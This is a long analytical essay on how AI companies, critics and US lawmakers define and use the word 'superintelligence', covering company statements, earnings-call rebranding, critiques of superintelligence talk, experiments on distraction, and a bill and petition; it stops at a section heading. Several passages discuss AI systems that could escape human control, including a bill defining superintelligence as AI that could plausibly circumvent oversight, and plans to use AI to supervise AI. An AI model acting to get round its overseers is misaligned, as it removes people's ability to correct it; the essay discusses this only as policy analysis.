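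In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever defined superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Such systems might not meet that definition. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI has to work largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value, so a system that beat experts in most domains might be little more than AGI. The comparison with a corporation is about the quantity of work, which enough copies of a merely competent worker could match.

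In 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed that an international authority inspect any AI project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. Inspectors can measure computing power without first deciding what superintelligence is, though the founders suggested no figure for the threshold. They explicitly kept their own products out of the discussion of superintelligence and wanted lighter treatment for existing systems, whose risks they compared with those of other internet technologies.

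Six weeks later, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Sutskever announced a team that would work out how to make AI systems "much smarter than humans" follow human intent. In a footnote, they explained that they wrote "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. They were unsure how fast AI would develop, so they chose the harder target. This reason for choosing the word was technical and central to their plan, because OpenAI's existing training methods relied on people to judge a model's answers and would stop working once the answers were too clever for them to judge.

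That argument suggests a test, although Leike and Sutskever didn't propose one. Researchers could plant errors in a machine's work and see whether experts find them. But experts might also miss errors in ten million lines of code by a mediocre programmer, because there is so much to read. Their failure to supervise a machine therefore doesn't prove that it is smarter than they are.

Leike and Sutskever planned to build a roughly human-level AI researcher and then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. Enough copies of this researcher would come close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, so OpenAI was in effect proposing to use one form of superintelligence to control another.

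In May, OpenAI's leaders gave ten years as a conceivable timescale. In July, Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". Neither forecast would be wrong if nothing arrived, because "conceivable" and "could" mean only that something is possible.

### A company's only product

Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, as Fortune (2024) reported. In their founding notice, the three wrote that superintelligence was "within reach" and that the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They planned to increase capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without the distraction of ordinary product releases.

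The founding notice does not define superintelligence. It is short, and Sutskever may have meant what he had meant at OpenAI a year earlier. Still, a definition matters more here than it would for most companies. When a firm sells a new model every few months, customers can judge each one, but Safe Superintelligence planned to release nothing until it had finished, and outsiders could not tell from the notice what finishing would involve.

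### Meta's personal superintelligence

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" because Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. He didn't give details. He predicted that everyone would have a personal superintelligence to help them reach their goals, make things, have adventures and be better friends. People would probably use it through devices such as glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears.

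Helping someone be a better friend does not require superhuman intelligence, since plenty of people are good at it. Zuckerberg's superintelligence is "personal" because individuals would direct it. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

On the same day, Zuckerberg gave investors a much more demanding definition of superintelligence. According to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025), he described it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way" and expected it within years. Like Good's definition, this allows no exceptions, but it does not require AI to surpass humans by a wide margin.

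"Everyone" also raises the question of resources. Meta expects to make $135 billion to $145 billion of capital investments in 2026, and 3.64 billion people use its apps each day, according to its quarterly results (Meta, 2026). Even if all the money went on computers for AI, that would be less than $40 per user. Users share the computers and few need them all day, so each person could still use a powerful system for a few minutes at a time. But a system that can outwork a corporation when it has a data centre to run on may be of little help to someone whose share of the computers is worth $40.

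Zuckerberg later used the phrase when talking about products. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that he promoted "superintelligence for everyone" in August 2026, in the same week that Meta released several models, including one small enough to run on a laptop. In October he called the launches of Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and Muse Wonder, a new model, "major milestones" towards personal superintelligence. He did not claim that any of these products was superintelligent, but without a description of the goal, it is hard to tell a milestone towards it from any other improved product.

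### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, used "superintelligence" in two senses in his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wrote that AGI is often seen as matching human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond it. He doubted that anyone knew how to keep such a system under control, so he proposed to build "humanist superintelligence" instead, which would tend to specialise in particular domains and have limited autonomy. In an announcement, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), he described humanist superintelligence as advanced AI designed to stay controllable, aligned and in service to humanity.

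By that description, a machine that surpassed everyone at everything but escaped control would not be a humanist superintelligence, while a diagnostic program that stayed under control might be. The description's only word about ability is "advanced". Specialising may well be a sensible way to make AI safer, but much of the safety comes from giving up the generality that made the first machine a superintelligence.

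Suleyman's main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sets its readers, while human doctors solved about 20% at best and ordered more expensive tests. The lead is large, the task is defined, and others could repeat the comparison. However, the journal's cases are unusually hard, so the doctors' score is weak evidence of how well they diagnose ordinary patients. Suleyman also doesn't specify whether the doctors could look things up or consult colleagues, as they would in a hospital.

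Suleyman expects "medical superintelligence" within a few years and describes it as "expert level performance" across all of diagnosis, and skill at planning treatment. "Expert" is two levels below "Superhuman" on DeepMind's 2023 scale, so a machine could be a medical superintelligence in his sense without being better than the best doctors.

### Anthropic's other words

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has preferred the term "powerful AI". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that "AGI" had picked up too much science fiction and hype. He used "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work for days or weeks on its own, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarised it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

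Amodei uses a modest term, but the system he describes could well count as an ASI. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind would require an ASI to outdo perhaps 200,000 years of expert work in about one year. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of work in that time, 50 times as much. If coordination wasted 95% of the effort, 500,000 years of useful work would remain. The copies might still fall short in the fields that "most" leaves out, or where they had to wait for experiments. But anyone who judged the companies' expectations by how often they write "superintelligence" would badly underestimate Anthropic's.

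### "1000x smarter"

In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", the day after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he asked how people could keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He used the figure hypothetically and did not define superintelligence by it or predict when a machine would reach it.

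The figure has no clear meaning without a unit. If it refers to output, a thousand copies of a human-level program might reach it. In chess, odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to a difference of 1,200 rating points, roughly the gap between a club player rated 1,600 and the world's best. By that measure, some people are already 1,000 times better at chess than others, but nobody has a comparable scale for "every field".

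Wang also argued, more specifically, that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field, and that the remaining obstacle is a lack of "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", as quoted by Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*. The proof is strong evidence about mathematical reasoning but weaker evidence about every other field, because recent models still score near chance when judging which research proposals are better. Wang could reply that such judgement is a kind of know-how, but then "know-how" includes much of what other people mean by intelligence, and his claim that intelligence is no longer the obstacle becomes partly a matter of definition.

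On the same day, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. This seems to conflict with Wang's use of "arriving", but neither man proposed a test that could settle who is right.

### Which claims anyone could check

The table applies the earlier questions about definitions to the companies' statements. The companies all judge a machine mainly by what it can do rather than how it works inside, so the last column shows whether each statement includes a test.

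| Statement | Comparison class | Tasks | Margin | Resources | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | AGI | not stated | "dramatically more capable" | not stated | none |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | humans | not stated | "much smarter" | not stated | none |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | none |
| Amodei, 2024 ("powerful AI") | a Nobel Prize winner | most relevant fields | "smarter" | millions of fast copies | none |
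| Zuckerberg to investors, July 2025 (Axios) | humans | all | any | not stated | none |
| Suleyman, general sense | humans | all | "far beyond" | not stated | none |
| Suleyman, medical sense | medical experts | diagnosis and planning | none needed | not stated | journal cases, for diagnosis |
| Wang, 2026 (TheWrap) | humans | every field | "1000x" (as an example) | not stated | none |

Suleyman's diagnostic result is the only claim in these texts that comes with a test, and it concerns narrow superhuman performance. OpenAI's description of systems that surpass experts in most domains and match a large corporation's output could be checked if someone listed the domains and chose a measure of output. So could Amodei's description. Safe Superintelligence's notice and Zuckerberg's letter mostly announce an ambition. Musk's statement is phrased as a factual claim but contains nothing a reader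 could check.

Companies that give no test for superintelligence are not necessarily being evasive, since Genewein and colleagues have no practical test either. But the lack of a practical test is a better excuse for a company that calls superintelligence a goal than for one that announces it has arrived.

### The earnings calls of autumn 2026

In October 2026, about a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", CNBC compared the terms chief executives used when presenting quarterly results. It reported that Zuckerberg and Musk had switched to the new term, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had kept "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Amazon's Andy Jassy said "AI" more than a dozen times in his opening remarks.

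Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk simply switched terms. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had been discussing personal superintelligence for more than a year, and EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026) confirms this from his 2025 letter. Musk used both terms. PC Format's *Musk oraz Zuckerberg ulegają Trumpowi i wymieniają AI na SI* (2026) reported that he told Tesla's investors the company's humanoid robots did not yet use any advanced AI or SI.

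Microsoft was also inconsistent. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, kept to "AI" on the call but used "SI" eight times in his letter to shareholders, according to *AI 대신 SI* (문, 2026). *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) claims that all three companies dropped "AI" from their earnings releases in a coordinated effort to justify more spending. It relies on a single social media post, and its claim about Microsoft conflicts with 문's report that the company kept "AI" in its results.

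Musk's companies changed their wording the most. Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI business from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. SpaceX now reports revenue for a "Super Intelligence" segment, which runs the chatbot Grok and rents out computing capacity. The segment took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than the satellite internet service Starlink, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. That revenue reflects demand for chatbots and computing capacity, and would be the same if SpaceX had called the segment "AI".

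### Drift and motive

AI companies now use the word much more broadly than they did. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders reserved it for systems that did not exist and warned against applying the same standards to weaker ones. Three years later companies were also using it for a chatbot already on sale and for renting out the computers that run such programs. But the older meaning survives. Wang's warning in November 2026 only makes sense if he meant something far more capable than people, and Google DeepMind's researchers had raised their standard for ASI earlier that year. A few prominent statements can show that both uses exist, but not how common each is. Measuring that would require counting uses in a full set of company documents, including those of companies that rarely use the word.

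It is much harder to tell why companies chose the word. The order cannot be the reason for Zuckerberg's phrase, which is over a year older. Musk announced the SpaceXSI name after a follower on X asked whether he would adopt Trump's suggestion, so the order very probably prompted that change. But he might have changed the name to please the president, to attract attention or because he thought the new word was accurate, and his statement in November is consistent with all three motives.

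A wish to impress investors does not explain the pattern well by itself. Amazon and Alphabet also need investors to accept enormous spending on AI, but their chief executives kept the old term. Nadella used different words on a call with investors and in a letter to shareholders. Meta's shares rose by as much as 11% after Zuckerberg talked about superintelligence in July 2025, but Meta had just reported much better results than Wall Street expected. Drafts of the speeches or instructions to speechwriters would be better evidence of motive than anything the companies have published.

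## The charge that talk of superintelligence serves power

Writing in Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, called talk of superintelligence "a sophisticated apparatus of power". He and other critics make three claims: that people who talk about superintelligence profit from it, that the talk distracts from harms AI already causes, and that the word is meaningless. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. For example, a company could profit from talking about superintelligence even if the word had a clear meaning.

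### O'Sullivan's case

Many of the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from the people trying to build it, and O'Sullivan names Sam Altman and Elon Musk. He argues that by warning of catastrophe they cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that calls for huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people. He does not think it is an accident that the public then debates how to control an imaginary mind instead of asking why a warehouse's software is allowed to fire workers for being too slow.

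One of O'Sullivan's main pieces of evidence about motive is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. He concludes that it "was never about saving humanity". The episode is good evidence that the board could not restrain the company once its staff and its main investor objected, but weaker evidence about what anyone believed. Some employees may have thought OpenAI would be safer with Altman than without him, and the directors who dismissed him had nothing obvious to gain.

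O'Sullivan concedes that Bostrom organised incoherent fears into a rigorous framework, and that even very abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control. He objects to how companies and politicians distort these ideas, and says his proposals don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

### Gebru and Torres on the movements behind the goal

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Between them, they favour enhancing humans with technology, expect machines far more intelligent than us, hope to settle space, try to reason more rigorously and give great weight to future generations. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial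 General Intelligence?*, Torres, a former longtermist, says twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism when their aim shifted from breeding better humans to transcending humanity. Gebru says these ideas were once on the fringe of AI research, but that effective altruists have since put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies such as Anthropic.

This history may explain why some people want to build superintelligence, but it can't show whether the idea is sound. For example, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to expose biased algorithms.

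The TESCREAL label also covers people who want opposite things. Brennan concedes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that it helps outsiders see what many people in Silicon Valley take for granted, much as "liberal democracy" describes what Republicans and Democrats share. But Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Torres acknowledges the split and says the two sides share a vision of the future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That disagreement is very large, because it determines whether someone wants to build AGI or ban it.

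The critics answer that both camps help the companies, whatever they intend. Religion News Service quotes the writer Adam Becker as saying that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve all our problems. This is plausible as long as the warnings only make the product sound powerful, but if the warnings led to a ban, the companies would lose their most ambitious product.

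### Whether the talk brings in money

Companies have obvious reasons to promise superintelligence. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with a promise made in Washington in January 2025, when SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, helped announce an investment in AI infrastructure. Son said that artificial superintelligence would follow AGI and solve problems nobody had thought we could solve. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, mocks such promises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which puts the price of utopia at seven trillion dollars and attributes the figure to Altman.

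It is harder to show that talk of superintelligence attracts investment. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures that show funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that fear of catastrophe caused the increase and think ChatGPT explains it better. The timing supports their view, since Bostrom's book came out eight years before ChatGPT. Promises of superintelligence may still help a company raise more than its products alone would justify, though Amazon and Alphabet have kept investors' support while their chief executives mostly talked about "AI" rather than superintelligence.

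### Whether a speaker's interest counts against a claim

If people profit from talking about superintelligence, that affects how strongly their claims count as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they would be to make the same claims if the claims were false.

For example, suppose you think a claim is 20% likely to be true, and then a chief executive makes it. You judge that the executive would have a 90% chance of making it if it were true and an 80% chance if it were false, because it helps to attract investors. The odds in favour of the claim rise from 1:4 to 1.125:4, so you should now think it about 22% likely. Someone with nothing to gain might have a 60% chance of making the claim if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. Hearing it from them should raise your estimate from 20% to 60%.

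The executive's interest makes the statement nearly worthless as evidence, but your estimate would fall below the original 20% only if the executive were more likely to make the claim when it was false. Interest matters less when the speaker offers something other people can check. If a company publishes a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check it without knowing why the company published it.

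A prediction can come true even when the people making it have a financial interest in it. AI companies had such an interest in predicting rapid progress, and in mathematics they were right. Eye notes that Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* went to press in late 2024. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, argues that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020 and notes that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology they discuss. Since the book went to press, models have come close to full marks on some of the hardest mathematics tests available.

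### Warnings that seem to harm the speaker

Executives who warn that their own product could kill everyone might seem unusually credible, because companies normally play down such dangers. Swoboda and colleagues give the tobacco and energy industries as examples. An opinion piece in ITWeb uses the same two industries as a reason to distrust AI companies. The comparison is a good reason not to let an industry set its own rules, but it doesn't suggest that the danger is imaginary, since tobacco and oil companies concealed real dangers.

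Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, who directs research at Gebru's institute, reply that a frightening product also sounds like a powerful one. In *The AI Con* (2025), they describe talk of danger as a splashy way to win investment for companies or funding for research centres, and sum up their view as "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a critical survey of speculation about AI, adds the motive of keeping out smaller competitors, since leading companies often argue that only firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build AGI.

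These explanations are plausible, but they make it too easy to find a selfish motive. A company that denies danger can be said to be protecting its sales, one that warns of danger to be advertising its power, and one that asks for regulation to be shutting out rivals. If the theory fits whatever a company says, nothing a company says is evidence for it. How companies act when warnings are against their interests is more informative. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If they were right, OpenAI did not treat all talk of danger as good publicity. A critic could fairly answer that a vague warning about the distant future makes a company look important, whereas a specific complaint about a current product makes it look careless.

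### Warnings from people with less to gain

Some of the warnings came from people who had no AI company to promote. In 1863 Samuel Butler wrote about machines overtaking humans, as did Turing in 1951. Bostrom published his first definition of superintelligence in the 1990s, years before he founded his Oxford institute in 2005. Grba reports that the institute later took money from Musk and from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, but this funding can't explain what Bostrom had already written.

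Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. His departure makes it harder to explain his warnings as marketing for Google. He was 75, so he probably gave up less than a younger researcher would have, and his sincerity doesn't make him right. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, disagree so sharply that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong about the risk.

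The critics' best answer is that people outside companies have interests too. O'Sullivan argues that money from effective altruists has shaped what researchers study and whom governments listen to. Grba puts one such funder's grants for research on AI risk at about $412.5 million between 2012 and 2024. If funders choose researchers who are already worried, the number of worried researchers is weak evidence of the danger. But the $25.2 billion that went into generative AI is about 60 times as much as those grants, so people who chose their work only for the money would be more likely to build AI than to warn against it.

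The argument from interest also applies to people who play down superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that AI's present problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta had a commercial interest in avoiding rules based on those predictions. If interest were enough to refute a claim, Clegg's job would count against the distraction argument as much as Altman's would count against his warnings.

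### The distraction experiments

Many critics have said that fear of superintelligence distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday". An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's vivid stories make their subject easy to talk about, although it may not be the greatest risk.

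Hoes and Gilardi ran their three experiments on Prolific, an online research service, between February and June 2024 to find out whether such stories change what people worry about. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Each group saw five headlines with short introductions, on either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

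Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes in those ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

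| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | first | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
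| Impact (1 to 10) | third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. All other changes were increases, though only one was statistically significant. In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and roughly as serious.

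*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a defence of people who worry about existential risk, concludes from these results that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes told the University of Zurich, more carefully, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The more careful wording is better because five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and people can rate every problem as serious, whereas a legislature has to decide which bill to debate first. The results also concern warnings, so they do not show whether promises like Son's make people more tolerant of present harms.

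### Laws and official attention

O'Sullivan's claim is mostly about governments. He says President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite the same order as evidence against the charge of distraction, because it dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. These descriptions could both be accurate, since an order can cover many subjects and be strict about only one. The order is weak evidence about current policy, however, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025, eleven months before O'Sullivan's essay appeared.

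O'Sullivan also points to Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, later the AI Security Institute, which he says concentrates on extreme, hypothetical risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports a similar argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. To show that talk of superintelligence caused such a gap, researchers would need to know what officials would otherwise have done with the same staff and money. A government might have created no institute, or hired more inspectors for workplace software. Comparing budgets and staff time across similar countries could help to settle this, and would be better evidence than the titles of laws.

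Bender and Hanna make a related complaint about climate change. In a passage quoted in Eye, they say that people who care about humanity's future should be building support for cutting carbon emissions, but that there has been a "mad dash" towards larger models that use more energy. This is a fair criticism of companies that warn about AI while building ever larger data centres. It does not apply to Yudkowsky, whose proposed indefinite pause would stop the move to larger models. Brennan argues that the disagreement is factual, because whether people put AI ahead of climate change will naturally depend on whether they expect AI to threaten our survival within 30 years.

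### Which definitions have content

Grba claims that in stories about the coming of superintelligence, we can usually replace the word with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning. This is a useful test, and some statements fail it. Musk's announcement that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" would be no harder to check with "magic" in place of "super intelligence". Safe Superintelligence's founding notice is little better, because it did not define the company's only product.

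But the more careful definitions of ASI do rule some things out. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. Such a system might still have to wait years for the results of a drug trial, whereas magic could cure the disease overnight. Their definition also excludes Deep Blue, any single human and any model that judges research proposals no better than chance. Good's definition has content once we exempt activities that leave no room for improvement, and so does Yudkowsky and Soares's. Bostrom's is vaguer but still excludes a calculator. Grba's own description of ASI, as greatly surpassing humans in areas such as scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, is close to Bostrom's 1998 definition and means much more than "magic".

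Grba also objects that nobody has a precise definition of intelligence for measuring levels of AI, and that superintelligence would be a unique event with no precedent to guide predictions. The lack of precedent is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but it doesn't make the word "superintelligence" meaningless. The lack of a precise definition is a greater problem for measures that depend on a single scale of intelligence than for definitions that compare results task by task.

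Gebru and Torres also object that AGI can't be properly tested for safety. In the abstract of their paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they say that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an "undefined" system such as AGI. An engineer can load a bridge with more traffic than it will ever carry, but a machine meant for every task has no limited set of uses to test. A better definition would not remove this difficulty, because even "virtually all tasks", which is clear enough to exclude a chess program, covers far too many uses for anyone to test them all. Developers can test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but passing those tests doesn't show that the machine is safe at everything else. The objection is therefore a better reason not to build an ASI than to think the word has no meaning.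 Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, as do many of the people Torres criticises.

### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about what words such as "superhuman" imply about people. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in 2023 why he called machines "superhuman" when they lacked consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. Bengio asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor accepts that the brain might be some kind of computer, so this did not answer her question, which was whether a person is more than a performer of tasks.

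Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor asks whether everything a person does is a task. People play badly with a child, she argues, if they treat it as a problem to solve efficiently. She also criticises OpenAI's definition of AGI for counting only economically valuable work, which leaves out most of what people care about. In her view "superhuman" means human but more so, which is why we use the word for Superman, who loves and grieves as well as flies, but not for a cheetah that outruns us.

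Vallor is right that a machine could be better than us at every test without being more than human in her sense. But "superhuman" often has a narrower meaning, as when people call a program superhuman at chess, and "superintelligence" refers to intellectual ability in particular. Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, whether or not anyone pays for them, and doesn't imply that a machine that excelled at them would love or grieve. An author could accept all of Vallor's points about human life and still use Good's definition.

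Vallor also claims that calling AI "superhuman" gradually makes people value one another less. Her evidence is that when she says ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of words, someone in the audience usually replies, "But so are we." The reply shows that some people hold this view of humans, but not that the word "superhuman" led them to it. Researchers could test whether it does much as Hoes and Gilardi tested distraction, by varying the wording of articles about AI and then asking readers how employers should treat slow workers. Vallor agrees with Bengio that governments urgently need to control powerful but unreliable AI, and she thinks people can argue for that without calling AI superhuman.

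### Clear words and manipulation

Critics can accept that some definitions of superintelligence are coherent and still object to how people use the word. O'Sullivan's best example is talk of inevitability. He says that since the mid-twentieth century, forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. Such a date is close enough to justify investment now but distant enough to postpone questions about results, and a forecaster who renews the prediction every year can never be proved wrong.

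Executives can start from a reasonable definition of superintelligence and reach a convenient conclusion. They can argue that superintelligence is possible and therefore inevitable, that a responsible company had therefore better build it first, and that rules slowing that company down are therefore dangerous. No definition of superintelligence supports those inferences. Building it depends on data centres, and people could refuse to pay for them, supply them with electricity or permit their construction.

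ITWeb compares talk of inevitability with the millennium bug, the fault that made older computers misread dates after 1999. Some people predicted an apocalypse, which made a repairable problem seem beyond human control. But the fault was real, and fixing it took a lot of work. A company that ignored the warnings because consultants profited from them could have ended up with broken software.

Many people who fear superintelligence reject the idea that it is inevitable. Swoboda and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, which makes sense only if people can choose what to build. O'Sullivan suggests that developers might have to show that a system is safe before they release it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Supporters of a pause could accept both proposals, even though O'Sullivan regards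 much of their talk about extinction as a distraction.

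## Superintelligence in American bills, orders and petitions

In the year to September 2026, "superintelligence" acquired four different meanings in American politics, ranging from one that no existing machine meets to one that covers an email program's spam filter. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined the term in a bill that would have the government study the danger. The Future of Life Institute defined it in a petition to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar defined it in a bill that would make building a superintelligence a crime. President Trump then ordered the executive branch to use the term for all AI.

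A definition needs to be more precise in a law that can send people to prison than in a petition. Politicians can understand what a petition's signatories fear even if the definition leaves borderline cases open, but people subject to a criminal law must be able to find out beforehand whether they are about to break it.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill

Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. It defines ASI as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

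- It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It may be able to change or improve itself without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and so put humanity in grave and unprecedented danger.

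A machine that only matches humans at most tasks meets the bill's condition about ability, though most authors would call it an AGI. Under the bill, it is a superintelligence only if it might also escape control. Danger is therefore part of the definition, and a brilliant machine that could not plausibly get around its overseers would not be an ASI. At Microsoft, Suleyman instead made control part of the definition of "humanist superintelligence", so a machine that clearly met his definition could not be an ASI under the bill.

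Hardly anything in the bill depends on whether a machine meets the definition. Its duties would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train a system, which a data centre doing 10²⁰ operations a second would reach in under twelve days. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data and other material for testing by the Department of Energy, or pay at least $1 million a day. The threshold is crude, because a model trained efficiently with fewer operations could be better than one that crosses it. But developers can tell whether the duties apply by counting operations, without having to decide whether their models are superintelligent.

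The definition matters only for what the department would tell Congress. Department staff would assess whether systems under test might reach ASI and, if it seemed likely to arise, propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". Officials can work with a vague definition as long as they explain in their reports how they interpreted it.

### A petition for a prohibition

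The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the petition describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Good's 1965 definition, which used "far" instead of "significantly". Good had overlooked activities that leave no room for improvement, and the word "essentially" allows for them.

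"All humans" could mean each human separately or all of them working together. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS that a group of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined "would certainly count". His example would meet either definition, so it doesn't settle whether a machine that outperformed every individual but not a large laboratory would qualify.

The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026) quoted their demand that March in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. Nobody has specified how broad the consensus has to be. If Hinton and Yann LeCun continue to disagree about the danger as sharply as they have, one side could always claim that the condition had not been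 met.

### "Match or exceed" and "exceeds"

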